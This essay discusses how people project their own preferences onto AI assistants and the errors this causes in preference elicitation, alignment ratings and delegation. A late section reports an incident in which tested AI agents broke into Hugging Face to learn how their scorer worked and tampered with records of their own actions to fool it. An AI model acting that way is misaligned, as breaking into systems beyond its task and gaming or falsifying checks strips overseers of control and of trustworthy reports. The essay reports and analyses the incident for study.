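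One practical check is to ask whether raters would give the same labels if they knew how and why the developer chose the examples. Another is to have someone else draw the sample, since the developer usually has an interest in making the system look good.

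## Asking people for their preferences when they assume the AI shares them

People show an AI system what they want by comparing finished answers, writing instructions, answering its questions, scoring its work and choosing between options. Researchers call all of this preference elicitation. In each case, what people say depends partly on what they think the system already knows or wants.

Suppose a woman who hates night flights needs to get to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. If she thinks any sensible person would avoid night flights, and that the assistant would too, she might type only "cheapest flight, arriving by Friday noon". The assistant then books the cheapest flight, which leaves at 2 a.m.

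If she pictures the AI as a machine that takes instructions literally, she writes a page of rules, including a ban on departures after 9 p.m. The ban rules out a 9:15 p.m. flight that lands before midnight, which she would have taken, and allows a 4 a.m. departure.

Or she may picture the AI as a calculator that can only deal with prices and times, so she doesn't tell it that she wants to feel rested at the wedding. Her request then looks the same as the first one, although she didn't mention night flights for the opposite reason.

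### Why obvious preferences go missing

It is worth mentioning a preference if

(1 − q) × L > c,

where q is the chance she gives the assistant of satisfying the preference unasked, L is what she loses if it doesn't, and c is the effort of mentioning it. Say that a night flight would cost her £50 worth of misery and typing an extra line costs £2 worth of effort. If she puts q at 97%, she expects silence to cost £1.50 and says nothing. If the assistant really avoids night flights only half the time, silence costs her £25 on average.

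Projection raises q, so people may not mention even a strong preference if it feels universal to them. A traveller who thinks of her dislike as a quirk will mention it. But students with unusual answers in Krueger and Clement's study projected as much as everyone else, so the people who most need to state their preferences may not realise they need to.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a related habit, the "illusion of transparency", in which speakers tell listeners too little because they overestimate how visible their thoughts are. The traveller may think the assistant can tell that she hates night flights, even if she doesn't think it hates them too. This research is about human listeners, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who project more onto an AI system leave more out of their instructions.

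Short instructions don't prove that people are projecting. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026), people's instructions to a coding assistant averaged about 18 words, while instructions written by an AI averaged 755, but people may just dislike typing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators asked to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window did so only 34% of the time. The instructions weren't their own, so projected tastes probably had little to do with what they left out.

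### What happens to the things people leave out

Language models often meet requirements that users leave unsaid. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice. They put different subsets of the requirements into prompts and checked whether three language models also met the missing ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. But accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the prompt left a requirement out.

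The models did much better on missing requirements about format (70.7%) than on those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. They would probably do even worse on a personal preference, such as a dislike of night flights, because the researchers deliberately chose requirements that many people would share.

Users can also come to rely on a model's habit that later disappears. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unless the prompt asked for it. Similarly, a traveller whose assistant has always booked daytime flights has good reason to stop asking for them, but an update to the model could change which flights it books.

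Stating every preference isn't a complete solution either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they added more requirements to a prompt. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may handle long lists better.

### Writing for a literal machine

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The participants gave the human broad aims and left room for judgment. They gave the AI detailed steps and rules about when to stop, because they expected it to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One participant copied the whole brief for the human into the AI version, then added a demand for daily progress reports and an order never to make assumptions.

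The study can't show whether the extra detail would have helped, because no AI carried out these briefs. The participants were also early adopters who had worked with AI agents before, so some of their detail may have reflected sensible lessons from experience rather than a stereotype.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 programming students each had two text sessions with the same person, believing that the tutor was human in one and an AI in the other. In interviews, some students said that they had written more casually to the "human" and more explicitly to the "AI". Because only the label changed, this is better evidence that people's image of a machine affects how they write to it, although it relies on what students remembered doing.

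Ordinary users, by contrast, seem to be leaving more unsaid. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that only implied the requested action, for instance by pasting in a song without asking for a translation, rose by 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 sample had slightly more follow-up messages, which can leave more unsaid, but this could explain at most 4.5 of those points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users now trust the system to work out what they mean. However, they measured whether prompts stated the requested action, and a user can state the action clearly but leave out every preference about it.

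The same person could make both mistakes in one message. A professional might write three pages about how an assistant should search for flights without mentioning that she wants to sleep in a bed.

### Getting the assistant to ask

An assistant can fill some of these gaps by asking questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York. Each task had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, the requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to install it oneself. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's plan, while the rest saw a plan straight away. Two of the three plans each person received broke one requirement.

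People who had answered questions felt better understood and accepted 60% of plans unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They also accepted more of the faulty plans (52% compared with 39%) and spent less time reading each plan (55 seconds compared with 81).

The plans they accepted fit their preferences better. Without questions, the assistant picked between the preference options at random, so an average of 1.5 of the three parts went against what the participant would have chosen. When it asked two questions, the average was 0.5. People therefore had fewer reasons to ask for changes, which could account for much of the extra acceptance even if they checked just as carefully.

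More worryingly, participants who answered questions pointed out the error 23% of the time when it was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 37% when it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. Unwanted options in the second case may have drawn some attention to the error, but people may also assume that an assistant that has asked about a subject has got the rest of it right. For example, a traveller who has told the assistant that she likes window seats might not check the flight's arrival time.

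Questions also fail when people have no preference to report yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

The researchers then built simulated shoppers who could form some preferences only with this kind of help. One model found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences, but shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a five-turn conversation. The second figure depends on how the researchers designed the shoppers, so real customers might do better or worse.

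### Being wrong about oneself

People can also misjudge their own preferences, even when they know exactly how an assistant behaves. The traveller might say that price matters most to her, then pay £80 extra for a daytime flight every time. Telling her more about the assistant wouldn't correct this error, but asking her to choose between pairs of flights would reveal it.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. The effort an email required predicted their choices well (correlation 0.597), while its urgency didn't predict them at all. Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important factor. A system that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than one that weighted them equally (58.9%). Weights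 based on participants' actual choices predicted 61.3%.

The gap between people's words and their choices is smaller than it sounds. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in average rank, at 2.06 and 2.18. The correlations also come from only 16 types of email, so the true correlation for urgency could be as strong as about 0.5, positive or negative.

Beliefs about the AI may also have affected the choices. Participants wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unusual ones. Lai and colleagues suggest this may be because participants trusted the AI more with predictable replies.

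People sometimes have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Answering for other people

Developers sometimes ask raters which reply most users would prefer. Some don't make clear whose preference they mean. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful.

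Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A, but only 40% of the public does, and each rater knows only their own taste. If they reason perfectly, as in the earlier example of cooperators and defectors, those who prefer A will estimate that two thirds of people agree with them, and the others will estimate that one third prefer A. When the developer asks which reply most users would prefer, every rater names their own favourite, so 60% of the labels go to A. The developer has collected the raters' tastes but believes she has learned about the public. If she also asks the raters what they want for themselves and treats the matching result as confirmation, she counts the same tastes twice.

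Asking for a number loses less information. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) had annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. In the example, the average estimate for A would be 53%, which is still wrong but closer to the true 40%.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people to read pairs of often offensive comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, and to judge whether a moderator should treat the two alike. Participants then guessed how the average American would answer. Their guesses matched their own answers 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ participants and 90% among people over 67.

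This is weaker evidence of projection than it looks, because most answers favoured equal treatment. If 80% of the answers to each question did so, two unrelated answers would match at least 64% of the time. The differences between groups are mixed evidence for projection. People who had only finished high school were more likely than graduates to favour equal treatment and more likely to think the average American did, as projection would predict. But when people were compared by age, the group that favoured equal treatment more was less likely to attribute that view to the average American.

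Projecting one's own preferences onto the public can do harm because people want different things from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries said an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. Even those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about it, with some asking for sources and others for expert opinion or unpopular views. Some people wanted a human-like AI and others objected to one.

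These figures may exaggerate disagreement, because the answers averaged only 40 words and people may have left out what they took for granted. A respondent who doesn't mention kindness might assume that any decent assistant is kind, or think that a machine can't be. Which they assume may vary by culture. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that Chinese respondents cared more about connecting with an ideal AI, and less about controlling it, than European Americans did.

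Some studies ask raters to answer for a specific person. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators judged which of two coding replies better served a user described to them. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) asked annotators to choose for a famous person and to assume that this person likes replies that support the person's own views. This instruction limits self-projection, but only by giving every annotator the same stereotype.

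When possible, it is better to ask people what they prefer than to guess. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study covered emotions rather than preferences, but both are easier to know in oneself than in someone else.

### Keeping the questions apart

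A developer can ask the traveller three separate questions.

| What the developer wants to learn | Question | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Which of these two itineraries would you rather receive? | She may have no settled preference, or answer as she thinks the system ought to learn. |
| What she thinks the assistant will do | If you didn't mention flight times, how many of ten bookings would be night flights? | She may base her prediction on her own taste. |
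| What others want | How many of ten travellers would choose the first itinerary? | She may treat her own taste as knowledge of the public. |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a format similar to the first one, asking people which answer they would prefer to receive. When people repeated 75 of these comparisons in a second session, they chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time if they had first called that answer much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. A developer should therefore repeat some questions before concluding that two formats give different results.

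The wording should also make clear that the traveller is choosing for herself. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research that found annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they think their answers will shape a system.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) put two questions on one page. Annotators chose which of two answers looked more like a real platform user's work, and which they would rather like or endorse. The instructions told them to treat these as separate judgments, but people may still try to make their answers consistent. Showing the questions on different pages, in random order, would help show whether they do. Coyne goes further and recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own way of collecting and combining answers.

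The second question in the table can help developers find preferences that people leave unsaid, but it is the one they are most likely to skip, since they can observe what the assistant does. Suppose the traveller pays £80 more for a daytime flight and predicts that the assistant will book one night flight in ten bookings, but it books five. She probably didn't mention night flights because she thought she didn't need to, so the assistant should ask about them. If she predicts nine night flights and still doesn't mention them, she may believe it would be pointless to ask the assistant to avoid them, so it should tell her that it can.

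## Judging whether an AI system is aligned

A digital assistant can know someone's rules and precedents and still miss the values behind them. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a case much like the following. A professor on holiday leaves an assistant to answer her email, and a student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The professor has turned down such requests before because she values consistency, so the assistant politely refuses in her name. She would have said yes, because this emergency was serious enough to outweigh her rule.

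People who call an assistant aligned may mean that it did what they wanted, that it will do so in new cases, or that it shares their goals. All three judgements depend, to different degrees, on a guess about the assistant's preferences.

Judging what the assistant did takes the least guessing. If the professor reads the refusal, she knows it was wrong. But she may see only a note that the assistant dealt with 14 messages. If she assumes that it thinks as she does, she will imagine that it sent the replies she would have written, and won't open the actual ones.

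To predict what the AI will tell the next student, she needs some idea of what it is trying to do. If it copies her precedents, it will refuse again, however serious the emergency. If it weighs kindness against consistency and got the balance wrong this time, it might say yes to a student who is in hospital. The refusal she read fits both explanations, so her prediction depends on her guess about the AI's preferences. A good reply wouldn't have shown her which explanation was right either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes values as highly sensitive to context.

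A user's judgement of whether an assistant shares her goals is entirely a guess about what it wants. An assistant that wants students to be treated well and one that wants her approval would write the same email whenever she was likely to check it. An assistant could also share her goals and still refuse a request because it didn't realise how serious an emergency was. For everyday use, she mostly needs to know how the assistant will behave in new cases. Shared goals matter mainly because they would give her a reason to expect good behaviour in situations that nobody has tried.

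### How aligned a system seems

Hegemann and colleagues' scale measures how aligned a system seems to the person using it. Users rate how much they agree with each of 13 statements, from 1 to 5. Eight statements are about whether the system understands what matters to them, and five are about whether its actions fit what they want.

To check the scale, Hegemann and colleagues showed each of 658 people one of four scenes. In two, a self-driving car made a left turn, either carefully or riskily. In the other two, a travel agent planned a budget trip to London, but in one version it picked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The risky turn lowered the car's action score by 0.81 standard deviations but its understanding score by only 0.24. The travel agent's mistakes lowered its scores by 0.96 and 0.45. People therefore seem to judge action and understanding separately to some extent.

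The separation between understanding and action may partly reflect how the statements were worded. All five action statements are negative, such as "led me away from what I wanted", and all eight understanding statements are positive. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would separate the two scores even if they saw no difference between understanding and action.

The statements also combine things that a developer would want to keep separate. In one action statement, the system "prefers a different outcome than I do". Someone who agrees with it after the Ontario mix-up may have interpreted a mistake as a preference. In one of the understanding statements, the system and the user "have similar identities", so a person who feels that an assistant is like her will give it a higher score for understanding, whatever it does.

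Some of the confidence people have in AI systems is justified. In interviews described in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), participants examined an AI's account of their values. Personas based on their chats matched them on 77% of personalised questions, compared with 25% for "anti-personas". By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But an AI can understand people's values without sharing them, as a good salesman can with his customers. The paper also raises the concern that an AI could talk people into views they don't hold. The AI's account would then match them better because they had changed.

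*AI and My Values* (2026), which also studied how people judge an AI's account of their values, distinguishes perceived alignment from actual alignment. It warns that a persuasive explanation may sway people even if it doesn't reflect what the model is doing.

An agreeable system could probably raise its score without behaving any better. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to score well on their scale may learn to appear understanding, and they recommend measuring its behaviour as well. BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a review by a behavioural-science company, reports that language models tend to support what users say, partly because training rewards them for human approval. It also reports that people trust a model more when it adds caveats, even if its answer is inaccurate.

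This evidence is indirect. A proper test would show all participants the same decisions by the same assistant, but have the assistant also agree warmly with the opinions of a randomly chosen half. If that half gave the assistant a higher alignment score but predicted its next decisions no better than the other half did, the difference in scores would be illusory.

### A model of delegation

A false impression of alignment does harm when people act on it. He and colleagues modeled this as a user deciding whether to hand a decision to an AI system. One of their examples is a request for a donation. A woman, for instance, might have to decide how much to give to a charity she doesn't know.

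| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | The best donation for someone of average taste, which depends on how good the charity is. It is measured from the usual amount, so it averages zero. |
| σω | The standard deviation of ω across charities |
| θ | How much more (or less) than the average person she likes to give |
| a | The amount that goes to the charity |
| c | What it costs her to research the charity |
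| σs | The standard deviation of the error in what her research tells her |
| b(ω) | The AI's bias, meaning how far its donation is from ω |
| r | The share of that bias she anticipates, from 0 to 1 |
| ρ | The share of her own taste she projects onto the AI, from 0 to 1 |

Her ideal donation is ω + θ, and her loss is the squared distance from it, (a − ω − θ)². She has three options.

She can give θ, her own usual amount, without looking into the charity. Her average loss is then σω². She can research the charity, which costs c plus σs²σω² ÷ (σs² + σω²) for errors in what she learns. In the examples below, research is perfectly accurate, so it costs only c. Or she can delegate, in which case the AI gives ω + b(ω), whatever her taste. Her real loss is then the average of

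(b(ω) − θ)²,

but she thinks that the AI will give ω + r × b(ω) + ρ × θ, so she expects to lose

(r × b(ω) − (1 − ρ) × θ)².

She picks the option with the smallest expected loss.

### Projecting an unusual taste

Suppose the AI always makes the ideal choice for an average person, so b is zero. Let σω be 1 and ρ be 0.4, close to the typical slope in the experiment. The woman's taste is 1.3 away from the average.

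| Option | Loss she expects | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | (0.6 × 1.3)² = 0.61 | 1.3² = 1.69 |
| Give her usual amount | 1 | 1 |
| Research the charity | c | c |

She does the research if it costs less than 0.61, and the AI then makes no difference. If it costs more, she delegates and loses 1.69. She should never delegate, because she would lose only 1 by giving her usual amount. Delegating is the biggest mistake when research costs just over 0.61, because she then loses almost 1.1 more than if she had done the research.

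Someone whose taste is only 0.5 from the average stands to lose much less. He expects to lose 0.09 by delegating but actually loses 0.25, so he delegates by mistake only when research costs between 0.09 and 0.25.

People with very unusual tastes can be better off than people with fairly unusual ones. Suppose each user projects 40% of her taste onto the AI. A user whose taste is 1.6 away from the AI's expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, so she may delegate and actually lose 2.56. A user at 1.7 expects to lose 1.04. She can lose at most 1 without delegating, so she never delegates.

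### How a better system can leave users worse off

Suppose a user has exactly average taste, so he has nothing unusual to project. The AI always gives too much, and he anticipates half of this bias (r = 0.5). At first the bias is 2.1, so he expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, and doesn't delegate.

The developer then reduces the AI's bias to 1.9. The user now expects to lose 0.95², or 0.90, by delegating. If research costs more than that, he delegates and actually loses 1.9², or 3.61. Before the improvement, he would have lost at most 1.

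The AI is better, since delegating to the old version would have given him a loss of 4.41. He is worse off because the improvement led him to use it. In this example, he starts to delegate when the bias drops below 2, but delegating doesn't give him a better result than choosing his usual amount until the bias is below 1. A smaller r widens the gap between these thresholds. When r is 0.2, the top of the range He and colleagues estimated, he could start delegating to an AI with a bias of almost 5.

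### What these results depend on

Both examples assume that the act of delegating adds no loss of its own. A small added loss would prevent some of the harm. If delegating added 0.1 to the second user's loss, he would expect to lose slightly more than 1 in total and would refuse. For the woman to refuse, it would have to add at least 0.39.

They also assume that users get no feedback. A woman who saw the AI's donation and knew what she would have given would notice the gap of 1.3. But to know what she would have given, she would have to research the charity, which is the work she wanted to avoid. So people are likely to get the least feedback on the decisions they most want to delegate.

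In both examples, the AI treats every user alike, takes no instructions, and never changes except for the one update in the second. In practice, a user who knew that his assistant always gave 1.9 too much could tell it to give less. The second example also assumes that the user notices the improvement, because a user who still expected the old bias would keep refusing and would not be harmed.

The experiment doesn't test any of this directly, because no participant had to decide whether to let the chatbot choose for them. The model shows that the errors participants made could lead people to delegate too much, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

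### Rejecting a system that would have served you

In the two special cases above, users can err only by trusting an AI too much, but the general formula also allows them to trust it too little. When an AI's bias happens to match a user's unusual taste, she may expect it to serve her worse than it would.

In the experiment's dictator game, a person who gave away 50 of her 100 tokens would typically have expected GPT-4o to miss her preferred amount by about 10 tokens, but it would have missed by only one. If she had refused to let it choose for her, she would have turned down an assistant almost exactly as generous as she was.

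A hostile or cold image of machines can have a larger effect. Suppose a man of average taste has an assistant with a bias of only 0.5, so he would lose 0.25 by delegating. He pictures AI as pursuing its own ends, so he expects a bias of 1.5 and a loss of 2.25, and he never delegates. When research costs more than 1, he falls back on his usual amount and loses 1, which is 0.75 more than he needed to. In these examples, that is slightly worse than the result for the woman with the unusual taste, who trusted her assistant in the same situation and lost 0.69 more than she needed to.

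In this model, people who refuse can never lose more than σω², because the usual amount is always available. Distrust may therefore be the safer mistake for small donations, but it is much worse when people have no good default. Someone who can't understand a legal letter and has nobody to ask may lose a great deal by ignoring an assistant that could explain it.

Distrust is also harder to unlearn than trust, because the man who refuses to delegate never sees what the AI would have done, while the woman who delegates may eventually be shocked by what it gave. If he does try it, his expectations may affect what he gets. BIT cites research suggesting that people who expect a caring or a manipulative AI act in ways that bring out that behaviour. A suspicious user might hold back the details of his problem, get a vague answer, and decide that the assistant was hiding something.

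People seem to reject AI systems for reasons that have little to do with how well the systems serve them, as some parents did with the chatbot Dewey after its stranger mistakes. But the Dewey study did not show that anyone turned down a system that shared their goals. To show that, researchers would have to measure what people want and what the system would do, then let those people choose whether to use it.

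Suspicion of an AI system is sometimes justified. That depends on what the particular system does, which can be hard to establish even with very good records.

### Inferring aims from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, as well as over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

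OpenAI had given the agents test tasks with an automated scorer, and many of the agents involved in the break-in had impossible tasks. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their task had no proper solution, so a way to fool the scorer was more useful to them than an answer. Anyone who has sat an exam might guess instead that they broke in to steal the answers.

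An AI analyst classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive: 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. When the analyst picked a main motive for each agent, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want the records for some other reason. The percentages therefore support METR's conclusion, but less strongly than the gap between them suggests.

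The agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But several thought they had already lost. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent abandoned an experiment because it might spoil its own result. A researcher also pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have been following a habit. If an agent had given up a good chance of passing, that would be better evidence that it wanted to help the others.

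The records also show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, and most carried on anyway. They understood what the user wanted well enough to get a good score from someone who judged only their understanding.

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. In the reasoning METR saw, this tampering was always meant to trick the automated scorer, and agents rarely discussed how to avoid being noticed by humans. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed clearer cases. Someone who pictures AI as a schemer would probably assume that the agents were hiding from people.

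The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading, and they didn't have time to check its list of motives closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. A model that adopts an agent's perspective is a poor judge of that agent's motives, whether or not its involvement in the attack affected its analysis.

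The report contains a lot of information about what these agents were pursuing in July, but very little about what they would do elsewhere. Its scope didn't include whether they would have behaved worse under other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that question among those METR wants independent investigations to answer. The most direct way to answer it is to change the circumstances and observe how the agents behave, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't query it.

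### Predicting choices before seeing them

People who already know what a system did can easily find a motive that fits. Predicting its choice in advance is harder, and a wrong prediction is hard to explain away. He et al. paid participants for accurate predictions, and a developer could do the same with raters.

The professor could try this with her assistant. Before opening its replies to 20 emails, she writes down whether she expects each one to say yes or no, and what she would have said herself. If she guessed by tossing a coin, she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But if she and the assistant agree on 16 of the 20, she could get 16 right by assuming that it always agrees with her, so only the other four emails show whether she understands it.

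Raters shouldn't consult a chatbot during such a test, because the test is meant to measure what people believe. In the experiment, participants who copied text from the page made errors about 15% smaller than the rest, possibly because some of them asked a chatbot. But for a user deciding whether to delegate, trying the system on a similar problem first is a good idea.

The test may not stop anyone from projecting, since Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting even after they saw the right answers. The professor can still use it to learn how far to rely on her guesses. It is weaker evidence about whether the assistant shares her goals, because an assistant that wanted only her approval might be just as easy to predict.

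### Choosing cases where the rater and the system should differ

Most everyday cases are poor tests because nearly every explanation predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the professor is trying to decide whether her assistant shares her priorities or does what most professors would want. She would like 95% of its replies to ordinary emails under the first explanation and 90% under the second. Ten good replies in a row would then be only 1.7 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second.

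However, she has an unusual view about deadlines. On an email where that view matters, the first explanation still predicts a good reply 95% of the time, but the second predicts one only 20% of the time. One good reply to such an email therefore favours the first explanation by a factor of 4.75, which is about as much evidence as 29 ordinary good replies provide. Raters should therefore look for cases where they know their own taste is unusual. Someone with average tastes can't do this, because an AI that serves the average person will seem made for her.

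Developers can also look for preferences that a system may have but that raters would never think to project onto it. BIT cites a study in which AI agents preferred to trade with other AI agents, and with people who used AI, over ordinary humans. Humans showed no such preference. A woman who lets an agent hire a plumber would probably not notice this preference if one offer was clearly the best, because the agent would choose that offer with or without it. To test for it, she could give the agent two equally good offers, one written with AI and one without, and swap the labels on half the trials.

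This works less well if the system can tell that someone is testing it. The agents in the July incident thought about their scorer constantly. To distinguish an assistant that wants students treated well from one that wants approval, the professor needs cases where it has no reason to expect her to check, and those are hard to stage convincingly.

### Using raters with different preferences

A varied group of raters can cancel out self-projection. Suppose three raters have tastes of −1, 0 and 1, and each predicts the choice of an AI that will give 2 more than the average person wants. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.5, they predict 0.6, 1 and 1.4. These predictions differ only because the raters' own tastes differ, and the differences cancel out in the average, which is 1.

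That average is still only half the true figure, because all three raters underestimate the AI's bias in the same way. Averaging also wouldn't remove a stereotype of machines that every rater shares. The group also has to be balanced. If all three raters came from the same company and had a taste of 1, they would agree on 1.4 and might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Developers can check for projection by recording each rater's prediction alongside what that rater would have chosen. If predictions rise with raters' own choices, the raters may be projecting. Even if all the raters agree, the developer still has to compare their prediction with what the system does. Even with 300 participants, the average predictions in the experiment were far from GPT-4o's choices in most problems.
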